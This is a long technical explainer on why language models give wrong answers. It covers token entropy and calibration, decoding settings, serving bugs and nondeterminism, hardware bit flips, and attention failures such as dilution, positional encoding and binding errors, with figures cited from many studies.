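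The models could rarely use this information without help. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B complete an answer from each of 36 possible first characters. At least one of the 36 answers was correct for 64.2 percent of questions, but choosing among them by the model's probabilities raised accuracy only from 50.0 to 52.2 percent. When the model's original first character was wrong, it continued from the correct one more confidently than from a typical alternative 82.7 percent of the time, but more confidently than from its original character only 39.9 percent of the time.

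### Entropy over a long solution

A solution to a mathematics problem has hundreds of tokens, so a researcher has to decide how to combine their entropies. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three methods in *REWIND*. They sampled 20 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH500 and calculated how well each method separated right from wrong responses.

| Measure | Mean, right responses | Mean, wrong responses | AUROC |
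|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy of all tokens | 0.177 | 0.371 | 0.746 |
| Largest rise from one token to the next | 1.912 | 2.655 | 0.724 |
| Peak entropy | 3.147 | 3.787 | 0.677 |

Problem difficulty does not fully explain the link between high entropy and errors, though difficult problems might produce both. The model gave both right and wrong responses to 463 problems, and on 88 percent of these problems the wrong responses had higher mean entropy than the right ones.

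Peak entropy is the least informative of the three measures, probably because correct solutions also contain very uncertain tokens, for example where the model could take either of two valid approaches. This is a problem for using the peak to locate an error. The mean is more informative, but it describes the whole response, so it can't identify a particular token. Ding and colleagues use peaks and sudden rises in entropy to decide where to regenerate a solution, which improves accuracy. But the problems have no labels marking the first error, so the improvement does not show that entropy locates it.

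*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the entropy peak is a poor guide. The study marked the token at which Qwen3.5-9B committed to an answer in each of 500 full-sentence responses. That token had the highest entropy in only 20 percent of responses, and the peak was within one token of it in 32 percent.

### One answer in several wordings

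The probability of a single token can understate the model's support for an answer that has several wordings. In an example from Yeom and colleagues, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens "Saint" (0.244), "St" (0.115) and "C" (0.131) could each begin an accepted name for it, and their probabilities total 0.49. The most probable single token was "Mos" (0.312), the start of a different answer. Choosing the most probable token therefore gives a wrong answer, although the correct answer had more support overall.

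Yeom and colleagues therefore added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the correct answer. Across nine instruction-tuned models, this total was at least 0.2 in 16 to 47 percent of errors, and the share rose with model size. They conclude that larger models often fail despite having the answer available.

The figures support that conclusion less than they seem to. In roughly 80 percent of these cases, the model wrote a first token that fitted the correct answer and then continued it wrongly, for example writing "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" is therefore weak evidence that the model gave Adam Smith a high probability. The other cases, in which a different answer won at the first token, made up only 3 to 10 percent of all errors. Even there, splitting was mainly a problem for small models and for base models, which are trained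 only to continue text. In the large instruction-tuned models, nearly all the probability for the correct answer was on one token, and a wrong token had more.

Semantic entropy deals with wordings by measuring uncertainty over meanings. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented it in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect invented answers. The method samples N answers to the same question, puts answers with the same meaning into a cluster, and calculates the entropy of the clusters:

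SE = −Σₖ p(Cₖ) ln p(Cₖ),  p(Cₖ) = |Cₖ| / N

Here |Cₖ| is the number of answers in cluster k. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Canada, which might answer "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". The first and last answers mean the same thing, so the clusters have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the semantic entropy is 1.04 nats. Treating all four strings as different would give 1.39 nats.

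If every sample gives the same wrong answer, the samples form one cluster and the semantic entropy is zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers are wrong. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven sets of questions. Depending on the set, 39 to 99 percent of the questions the models got wrong produced a single cluster.

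Token probabilities can catch some of these errors. Pawar and colleagues combined the entropy of the leading candidates at each token with the variation in confidence across samples. Among the unanimous answers, this score was usually higher for wrong ones. Still, 21 to 56 percent of the wrong unanimous answers scored below the median for right ones, so both this score and semantic entropy would miss them. Semantic entropy also takes several runs per question, and it flags the whole question rather than a specific token.

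### Calibration and post-training

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by probability and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

|Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, N is the total number, acc is the share that are correct and conf is their average probability. If a model gives 100 answers a probability of 0.9 and only 70 are right, that bin has a gap of 0.2.

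Base models are often well calibrated, and according to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) this extends to the meanings of their sampled answers. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, tends to make calibration worse. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. They ran the tuned versions with and without the chat format to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the training.

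| ECE | Base | Instruction-tuned | Tuned, with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Most of the damage to calibration came from the training, though accuracy rose at the same time. Asking the tuned models how confident they were did not make them as well calibrated as the base models. On average, their confidence in an answer was also 16 to 27 percentage points higher when it appeared as their own than when the user had supplied it.

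One likely reason is that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

Post-training also changes how much probability a model gives to a wrong token. Yeom and colleagues examined errors in which the first token of another answer was more probable than that of the correct answer. The average probability of the wrong token rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in instruction-tuned Qwen models, but stayed near 0.3 in base models of every size. The confident error in the table of fictional examples is therefore more typical of large assistants, the models most people use.

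Poorly calibrated probabilities can still help identify errors. If a model is overconfident by a similar amount everywhere, its wrong answers can still have higher entropy than its right ones, and the AUROC is unaffected. All 16 models in the cueing study were instruction-tuned, and their first-token entropy predicted errors. But a cut-off, such as distrusting any answer with a probability below 0.8, needs to be set separately for each model.

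### When the interface hides the probabilities

Open models give researchers the probability of every token, while commercial interfaces return a few candidates or none. Pawar and colleagues asked for the five most probable candidates for each token, but GPT-5.4's interface returned only one.

One probability is not enough to calculate a margin or an entropy. Suppose an interface reports 0.90 for " Lyon" and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The entropy is 0.33 nats if the remaining 0.10 belongs to a single token, and 1.48 nats if all the other tokens share it equally. Both fictional examples fall within that range. A reader also can't tell from the reported value whether " Paris" came second or thousandth.

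A longer list of candidate tokens gives a more accurate estimate of entropy. For Llama-3.1-8B, Sok and colleagues found that the top 1,000 tokens gave almost exactly the true entropy when the remaining probability was spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. A short list can also omit the correct token, which ranked below the top 50 in 41 percent of the errors in their study.

When an interface does not report probabilities, a researcher can estimate them by asking the question many times and counting the answers. This works for alternative answers with high probability, provided that the interface samples from the model's unaltered probabilities. But an answer with a probability of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in 100 runs.

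### Errors made with confidence

Some errors occur without any clear sign of uncertainty in the next-token probabilities. On MATH500, Ding and colleagues found that 7.6 percent of all problems ended in a confident error with no clear spike in entropy. A model can be confidently wrong about a fact that it usually gets right, so a confident error does not necessarily mean that it has learned something false.

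Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for errors of this kind in three open models, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. They counted a fact as known if the model gave the correct answer in all six attempts. They then asked the same question after a different introduction, such as a request for accurate answers. Mistral-7B normally placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean. After an instruction to keep its replies "entirely grounded in facts and precision", it placed the trench in the Pacific.

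Changes like this produced errors on 4 to 14 percent of the known facts. With more natural introductions, between 9 and 43 percent of such errors were confident, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of confidence (first-token probability, the gap between the top two tokens or semantic entropy). The confident errors recurred across different introductions more often than other errors did, so they were not just noise.

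Simhi and colleagues then tried to correct errors by shifting the model's activations in a direction associated with right answers. This fixed 13 to 21 percent of the errors on known facts but only 5 to 7 percent of those on facts the model had never got right, even though both kinds of error can have the same high probability.

Measurements from inside a model can help predict errors. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) calculated entropy and rank at every layer of six models by converting the intermediate vectors into token probabilities. A classifier using these measurements predicted whether trivia answers were correct with 73 to 78 percent accuracy, compared with 57 to 74 percent for always guessing the more common outcome.

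Probabilities can show which token to examine and which alternatives were likely there, but not why one was the most likely. The token " Lyon" could have a probability of 0.90 either because the model had learned the wrong capital or because it had taken the city from an earlier sentence.

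## Errors introduced when a token is selected or the model is run

An answer can be wrong even when the network's weights are sound. The decoding rule may pick an unsuitable token, or the software or hardware that runs the model may corrupt the calculation.

### Greedy decoding, temperature, top-k and top-p

Suppose that after "The capital of France is" the network gives " Lyon" a probability of 0.40, " Marseille" 0.30, " Paris" 0.20 and " Nice" 0.10. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them.

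One adjustment is the temperature, T, which divides every logit before the softmax:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature below 1 favours the most probable tokens, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which is why people call greedy decoding "temperature zero". Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

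| Rule | " Lyon" | " Marseille" | " Paris" | " Nice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Sampling, T = 2 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0 |

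Greedy decoding and narrow top-k or top-p sampling never select " Paris" here. A high temperature raises its probability slightly, but raises the probability of " Nice" even more.

The settings also interact. Either a temperature of 0.5 or a top-p of 0.8 alone still allows " Paris" to be selected. Applying the temperature and then top-p excludes it, because the temperature raises the combined probability of " Lyon" and " Marseille" to 0.83.

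Developers exclude improbable tokens because long answers give them many chances to appear. If nonsensical tokens together have 0.1 percent of the probability at each step, plain sampling will pick at least one of them in 63 percent of 1,000-token answers.

Boman suggests separating scoring from selection by holding the logits fixed and changing only the selection rule. With an open model, a researcher can save the logits at the position of the wrong token and apply each rule to them. Any difference then comes from the rule, because the network doesn't run again. In the example, switching from plain sampling to greedy decoding raises the error rate from 0.80 to 1, a stage sensitivity of −0.20. If " Lyon" were correct, the same switch would lower the error rate from 0.60 to 0, a sensitivity of 0.60.

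### Three faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, a growing number of users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

One fault began on 25 August with a bad configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who asked questions in English got replies with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

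Another fault was in token selection. Its history began in December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The models calculated probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, the program that turns code into chip instructions, had converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. As a result, different steps sometimes ranked different tokens first, and the most probable token was dropped from the candidates. Engineers added a workaround, then rewrote the sampling code in late August 2025 to fix the cause. They also removed the workaround, which had been hiding a different bug.

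That bug was in an approximate top-k operation, a fast way of finding the most probable tokens. Such an operation may make mistakes among the least probable tokens, which hardly matters, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations this one returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. For example, if " Paris" has a probability of 0.99 and the operation drops it, rescaling assigns all the probability to tokens whose combined probability was at most 0.01.

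The bug appeared or not depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers eventually isolated it in a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5, could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, and switched to exact top-k, which is slightly less efficient.

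Either fault could put the same odd token into an answer, but the probabilities would show which fault was responsible. With the bad configuration, the server would give the odd token a high probability, while a sound copy of the model would give it a low one. With the top-k bug, the probabilities before selection would look normal, but the chosen token would not fit those probabilities.

The remaining fault was in routing. From 5 August, it sent 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine load-balancing change later raised the share to 16 percent in the worst hour. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got many bad replies while others got none.

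Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial releases missed these errors. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a single wrong token may not affect a benchmark score. The evaluations were also noisy, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems its customers use.

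Similar complaints can have different causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces another month of complaints, this time about the company's coding tool, to a lower default setting for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, and an instruction to keep replies short. The systems that run the model were working normally but receiving worse inputs and settings.

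### Different answers at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no chance, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. It often doesn't, because of how computers add.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer. The computer keeps only a limited number of significant digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because rounding removes each 4 in turn, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010.

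The order of the additions depends on how many users' requests the server processes in one batch, because the batch size affects the fastest way to divide the additions among a chip's cores. When the batch is large, each core can calculate whole sums, but when it is small, several cores may share one sum and combine their partial totals at the end, which changes the order. A user's logits therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is.

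In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute the changing order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Repeating a matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gives exactly the same result, and a typical run of a language model contains no operation that adds numbers in order of arrival. The lab instead attributes the varying results to changes in the batch, since an identical batch gives identical results.

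Thinking Machines Lab tested whether batching changes a model's answers by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then replaced the model's kernels (GPU routines) with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. Because the replacement changed only the arithmetic, this is good evidence that batching caused the differences.

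The fix makes the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the better of two batch-invariant versions. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described adding the method to SGLang, a program for serving models. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, *LLM-42*, which generates text quickly, checks it against a repeatable calculation and goes back if the two differ. This slows only the requests that need exact repetition.

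Rounding can decide whether an answer is right. Yuan and colleagues ran four open models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With the common 16-bit format bfloat16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or about three answers. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation in bfloat16 was 1.04 points.

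Answers diverge between runs where two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 percent in one run, but "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent in another. Long chains of reasoning contain many such near-ties, and the models that write them varied most between runs.

A server that handles one request at a time can still give different outputs for the same prompt. Most serving programs store the keys and values for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when a later request starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 multi-turn tasks in which a model used software tools. When the keys and values were recomputed for each request, repeated runs matched in every token and log-probability. With reuse, Qwen2.5-7B's output differed from the recomputed output in 37.4 percent of the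 tasks with 16-bit weights and in 82.5 percent with weights compressed to about four bits. The main difference in the compressed models was that reuse changed the margin between the top two tokens by more, while near-ties were only slightly more common.

In the same study's test on school mathematics, reuse corrected some wrong answers and introduced some new errors, but did not detectably change overall accuracy. Rounding can therefore directly cause a particular error without making the model less accurate on average.

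### Hardware faults

Occasionally, a high-energy particle or degrading silicon flips a single bit in a chip, and the program continues with a wrong number. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) deliberately flipped bits in three open models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters, using 13 sets of tasks to test how this affects answers.

Each run had one flipped bit, at a random place in the network. To imitate a computation fault, the researchers changed a value in the model's activations just after the model had calculated it. For a memory fault they changed a weight. They did this at one of three stages: while the model was reading the prompt, while it was producing the first token, or at a random later token. These are the average accuracies of the three models with computation faults:

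| Task | No fault | Reading the prompt | First token | Later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 83.7% | 82.8% | 79.5% | 83.7% |
| ARC (multiple-choice science) | 76.3% | 75.7% | 73.4% | 76.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 61.2% | 60.4% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 42.4% | 40.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% |

The model was most vulnerable to faults at the first token in all four tasks. On BoolQ and ARC the first token is the answer, so a later fault could hardly do any harm. In the longer tasks, some of the later faults may have hit positions that no longer affected the answer. When Huang and colleagues injected faults at chosen steps of one mathematics solution, most had almost no effect, but faults at two of the steps reduced accuracy by up to 10 percent.

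Faults in the last three or four layers of the network did the most damage, because little computation was left to dilute them. The worst bit to flip was the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit number. Flipping it can make a small value tens of thousands of times larger. Flipping that bit while one model was reading the prompt reduced its accuracy on BoolQ from 84 to 63 percent.

Because the first token is especially vulnerable, Huang and colleagues propose generating it twice. The second attempt reuses the stored keys and values and reprocesses only the last token of the prompt. If the two results differ, the system discards the run and starts over. This caught 82.20 percent of the computation faults that had reduced accuracy, and the first token took only 3.37 percent longer to appear. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the stored keys and values, so both attempts produced the same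 wrong token. The method could also raise false alarms when two tokens are almost equally likely, because reusing stored values can change the rounding.

These figures measure how harmful a fault is once it has happened, not how often chips fail. Many memory systems correct single flipped bits automatically. A bit flip is unlikely to have caused any one wrong answer, and it is almost certainly not the cause of an error that recurs on different machines.

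### What to check before looking inside the network

The easiest check is to reproduce the error by running the model again on exactly the same tokens, including any that the visible prompt doesn't show. Llama 3.2's chat template, for example, inserts a date into the hidden instructions. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests on two different days, the change of date alone produced different outputs for up to 37.6 percent of prompts, which looked like a hardware effect. Repeating the run 20 or 50 times also shows whether the error is constant or occasional.

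The next step is to fix the seed and the software. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, makes the random draws repeatable, but the arithmetic can still vary, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. To make the arithmetic repeatable too, a researcher needs to use the same program version, number format and type of GPU, and to run one request at a time without reusing stored prompts. The researcher can then restore the original conditions one by one to see which of them brings the error back. Users of a commercial model can't control any of this, but they can sometimes try the same model through another provider. For example, two of Anthropic's three faults did not affect third-party platforms.

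If the error persists, the next step is to inspect the logits at the first wrong token. If the correct token has the highest logit, the selection rule or a bug in it is responsible. If the wrong token's logit is only slightly higher than the correct token's, rounding may have caused the error, and running the model in 32-bit arithmetic is a good test. A large difference between the server's probabilities and those from a separate, trusted implementation points to a serving fault.

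Tracing an error through the prompt and the network takes more work, so it is worthwhile only if these checks show that the implementation is sound and the wrong token is clearly the most probable. The fixed set-up is still useful during tracing because, if unedited runs sometimes change their answer, a researcher who edits an activation and sees the answer change can't tell whether the edit was the cause.

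## How attention carries information to the answer, and how it fails

A model can write a wrong answer even when the right one is in its prompt. Attention heads have to copy the right answer from the prompt to the position where the model predicts the next token. They may put too little weight on it, or more weight on something similar. Even when the copying works, later layers may favour another token.

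### Heads that copy

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story introduces Ana Petrova and, pages later, reaches " Ana" again, the head raises the logit of " Petrova".

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes this as a two-step process. In one layer, a head at " Petrova" attends to the previous token and adds information about " Ana" to the vector at " Petrova". In a later layer, the induction head at the second " Ana" produces a query that matches this information, so it attends to " Petrova" and copies that token. One layer would not be enough, because the vector at " Petrova" starts with no information about " Ana". Barez and colleagues call this pair of heads an induction circuit.

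*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests how much models depend on induction heads to predict artificial sequences of tokens. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance level. A model with 3 billion parameters still did better than chance, but much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads at random made little difference.

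The same mechanism can copy the wrong token. If the story also has an Ana Lopez, both surnames follow " Ana", and a head that matches only the previous token cannot distinguish between them. This is common in ordinary text, where many different words can follow a word like "the" or "New" on a single page.

Retrieval heads copy facts from anywhere in a long prompt. To find them, researchers hide a short passage (the "needle") in a long irrelevant text, ask about it, and watch each head while the model answers. A head scores a hit when its largest attention weight falls on a needle token and the model generates that same token. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, give the score as

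RetrievalScore(h) = (1/|T|) Σ |gₕ ∩ k| / |k|

where T is the set of tests, k the tokens of the needle and gₕ the tokens that head h hit. A head that hits six of ten needle tokens in one test and four of ten in another scores 0.5. Ma and Okazaki counted a head as a retrieval head from a score of 0.1 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.05 in Qwen3-8B.

A head's high score shows that it attended to the token the model copied, but doesn't prove that it did the copying. Ma and Okazaki give some indirect evidence that it did. They trained each model to prefer its normal responses to those it gave with its retrieval heads switched off. On a benchmark with prompts of 128,000 tokens, this raised Llama's score from 46.40 to 48.68, compared with 47.19 when they switched off other heads instead. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 44.73 to 45.62, but switching off random heads raised it slightly more, to 45.86. They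 suggest that Qwen3 spreads retrieval over more heads. If so, a search for the one head that failed to copy a fact may find nothing in some models.

### Attention sinks

The weights of an attention head always sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing in the text matches the head's query. In most language models, much of this surplus goes to the first token or two, known as attention sinks, which every later position can attend to. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes sinks as absorbing redundant attention and notes that removing them can severely damage a model that generates text from left to right. A large weight on a sink is therefore not a fault in itself.

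Sinks have little to do with meaning. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that they persist when the text consists of random tokens. In Llama-2-7B, attention on the first token jumps at around layer 2, where that token's vector also suddenly becomes much longer. But there seems to be no universal mechanism. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies several components that produce the sink in that model, but for each component, some other model has sinks without needing it. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) adds that similar-looking sinks can come from different computations. Some newer designs let a head reduce its own output, which makes a sink less necessary.

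In error tracing, sinks are mainly a source of misreadings. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how attention falls with distance in several small models. In Llama-3.2-1B it fell steeply over the first 40 to 50 tokens and then levelled off, but at exactly 100 tokens it was 3.7 times as high as at 5 tokens. The position 100 tokens back was the start of the text, so they had measured the sink, and they left that measurement out of their analysis.

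### Dilution and competition

Because the weights sum to 1, every extra token in the prompt takes a share. Suppose the relevant token has an attention score 5 higher than each of n distractors, which all score the same. Its weight is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n)

| Distractors | Weight on the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 |

The relevant token is still the best match in every row, so it still has the largest weight. To keep a weight of 0.60 among 10,000 distractors, its advantage would have to grow from 5 to 9.6, because the advantage needed to hold a given weight grows with the logarithm of n.

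A token that strongly matches the query can keep most of its attention weight amid a lot of irrelevant text, but it loses about half if another token matches equally well. For example, if the relevant token scores 12 higher than each of 10,000 distractors, its weight is 0.94. Adding one token with the same high score cuts that weight to 0.49.

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), Liu tested which of these two effects causes errors. Each prompt contained one true statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and ended by asking for the code. The surrounding text was either neutral, such as random words, or made up of statements in the same format, some of which gave the river a different code. Liu kept the prompt length and the position of the true statement the same.

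With neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96 to 100 percent of the time, even at 32,000 tokens, but with competing statements it was right only 11 to 21 percent of the time at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Nearly all of the drop came from statements about the same item. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters scored 97 to 100 percent when no statement contradicted the true one, and 25 to 52 percent when at least one did.

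Liu also measured the attention on the true statement, using the eight heads that attended to it most when it stood alone. This attention explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much probability the right code lost, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the length explained 2 to 8 percent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the right code lost almost no probability until the attention fell to about 0.35, but its probability dropped steeply as the attention fell further.

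These results are good evidence that length alone does little harm in this task. They are weaker evidence about errors caused by competition, because a prompt that gives two codes for the river has no single right answer. Liu did not change the attention, so the link between attention and loss is a correlation. In prompts without contradictions, attention explained only 2 to 10 percent of the variation.

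The study also disputes an earlier argument that length itself lowers accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du and colleagues hid the filler text from the model's attention but numbered the positions as if it were still there, and accuracy fell. When Liu repeated this in the code-finding task at 32,000 tokens, hiding the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by about 46 percentage points, while leaving it visible had almost no effect. The drop probably comes from the gap in the position numbers, which never occurs in training. Length can still lower accuracy on other tasks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1 to 36.0 percent.

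In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a long list of connections between points and asked it to trace a path, which requires finding the right connection at every step. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90 percent to about 20 percent. All the connections look alike, so a longer list also contains more connections that compete with the right one.

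At most steps, the right connection was still among the top 5 percent of connections by attention in the retrieval heads. But the total attention on it dropped sharply as accuracy fell, much as in the dilution example.

Ye and colleagues then used the retrieval heads to adjust attention throughout the network. Before each new token, they select the tokens to which the retrieval heads attend most and add ln β to those tokens' attention scores in every head, which multiplies each selected token's term in the softmax by β. In the example with 1,000 distractors, a β of 4 would raise the weight of the relevant token from 0.13 to 0.37. Without retraining, the method improved results on two long-context benchmarks by up to 25 percent in relative terms, with prompts of 128,000 tokens. Too little attention to the relevant text was therefore a cause of at least some of the errors.

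Earlier work on long prompts focused on where information appeared. In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used information at the start or end of a prompt better than information in the middle. Ye and colleagues describe this problem as less pronounced in modern models, so a fact's position in the middle is no longer enough to explain why a model misses it.

### When distance changes the match

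Position can cause errors in another way, through the method that most current open models use to encode it. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates the parts of each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. The score between a query and a key then depends on the distance m between them, as a sum of waves:

S(m) = Σₙ |zₙ| cos(m ωₙ + φₙ)

The content of the two tokens sets the height |zₙ| and starting point φₙ of each wave. The wave's speed is ωₙ. In a typical set-up for Llama 3, the fastest wave completes more than 5,000 cycles over 32,768 tokens, and the slowest completes about a hundredth of a cycle.

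*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) describes two ways in which this can go wrong. The first is that fast waves can reverse the order of two words' scores. Suppose that, for a query at "country", the key for "France" scores higher than the key for "chair" by 1 + 2cos(m) when both are at distance m. The difference is 3 at distance 0 but −0.98 at distance 3, where "chair" scores higher even though neither word has changed. The second is that a head that relies on slow waves avoids such reversals but gives neighbouring positions almost identical scores, which makes it hard to find the item just after another one. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, there is a context length beyond which a given comparison has at least one of these faults.

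They also estimated which fault was the greater risk in 49 task settings. Reasoning tasks were relatively more prone to reversals, and tasks that involved finding one item among several similar ones were more prone to blurred positions. Strengthening or weakening the fast waves based on these estimates improved accuracy in 63 percent of the settings for Qwen3-8B, by up to 20 percentage points, and in 65 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by up to 25 points. These figures use the best of several adjustments for each setting, chosen and measured on the same examples, so some improvements would appear by chance even if the adjustments did nothing.

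### Binding errors

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) used two artificial tasks to study binding errors, in which a model attaches the wrong item to a name. In one, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and then KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each, and the model must give KEY1's value. In the other, the prompt gives the same key three values in turn, and the model must give the first. Every value is a single token from a list of about 50, so a random guess from the list is right about 2 percent of the time. In the main tests, the filler repeated the competing value 12 times to provoke errors.

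Karim and colleagues use two differences between logits to classify the errors. C is the list of candidates, V the correct one and z(x) the logit of token x:

GateGap = max z(v) over v in C − max z(x) over x not in C

ValueGap = z(V) − max z(v) over v in C other than V

GateGap is positive when the most probable token is one of the candidates. If it is negative, the model makes a gating error by writing something else, such as a punctuation mark. ValueGap is the logit margin measured only against other candidates. If GateGap is positive and ValueGap is negative, the model has made a binding error.

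Suppose the correct answer, " apple", has a logit of 6.5, " banana" has 8, and the best token outside the list has 5. GateGap is 3 and ValueGap is −1.5, so the model answers with the wrong fruit. If the outside token had a logit of 9 instead, GateGap would be −1 and the model would not name a fruit. Clearer instructions about how to answer might fix the second error, but not the first.

| Model | Filler tokens | Accuracy, two keys | Binding errors, two keys | Binding errors, first value |
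|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 256 | 10.7% | 65.0% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 256 | 27.6% | 59.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,048 | 38.5% | 98.2% | 53.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 256 | 99.5% | 100% | 98.7% |

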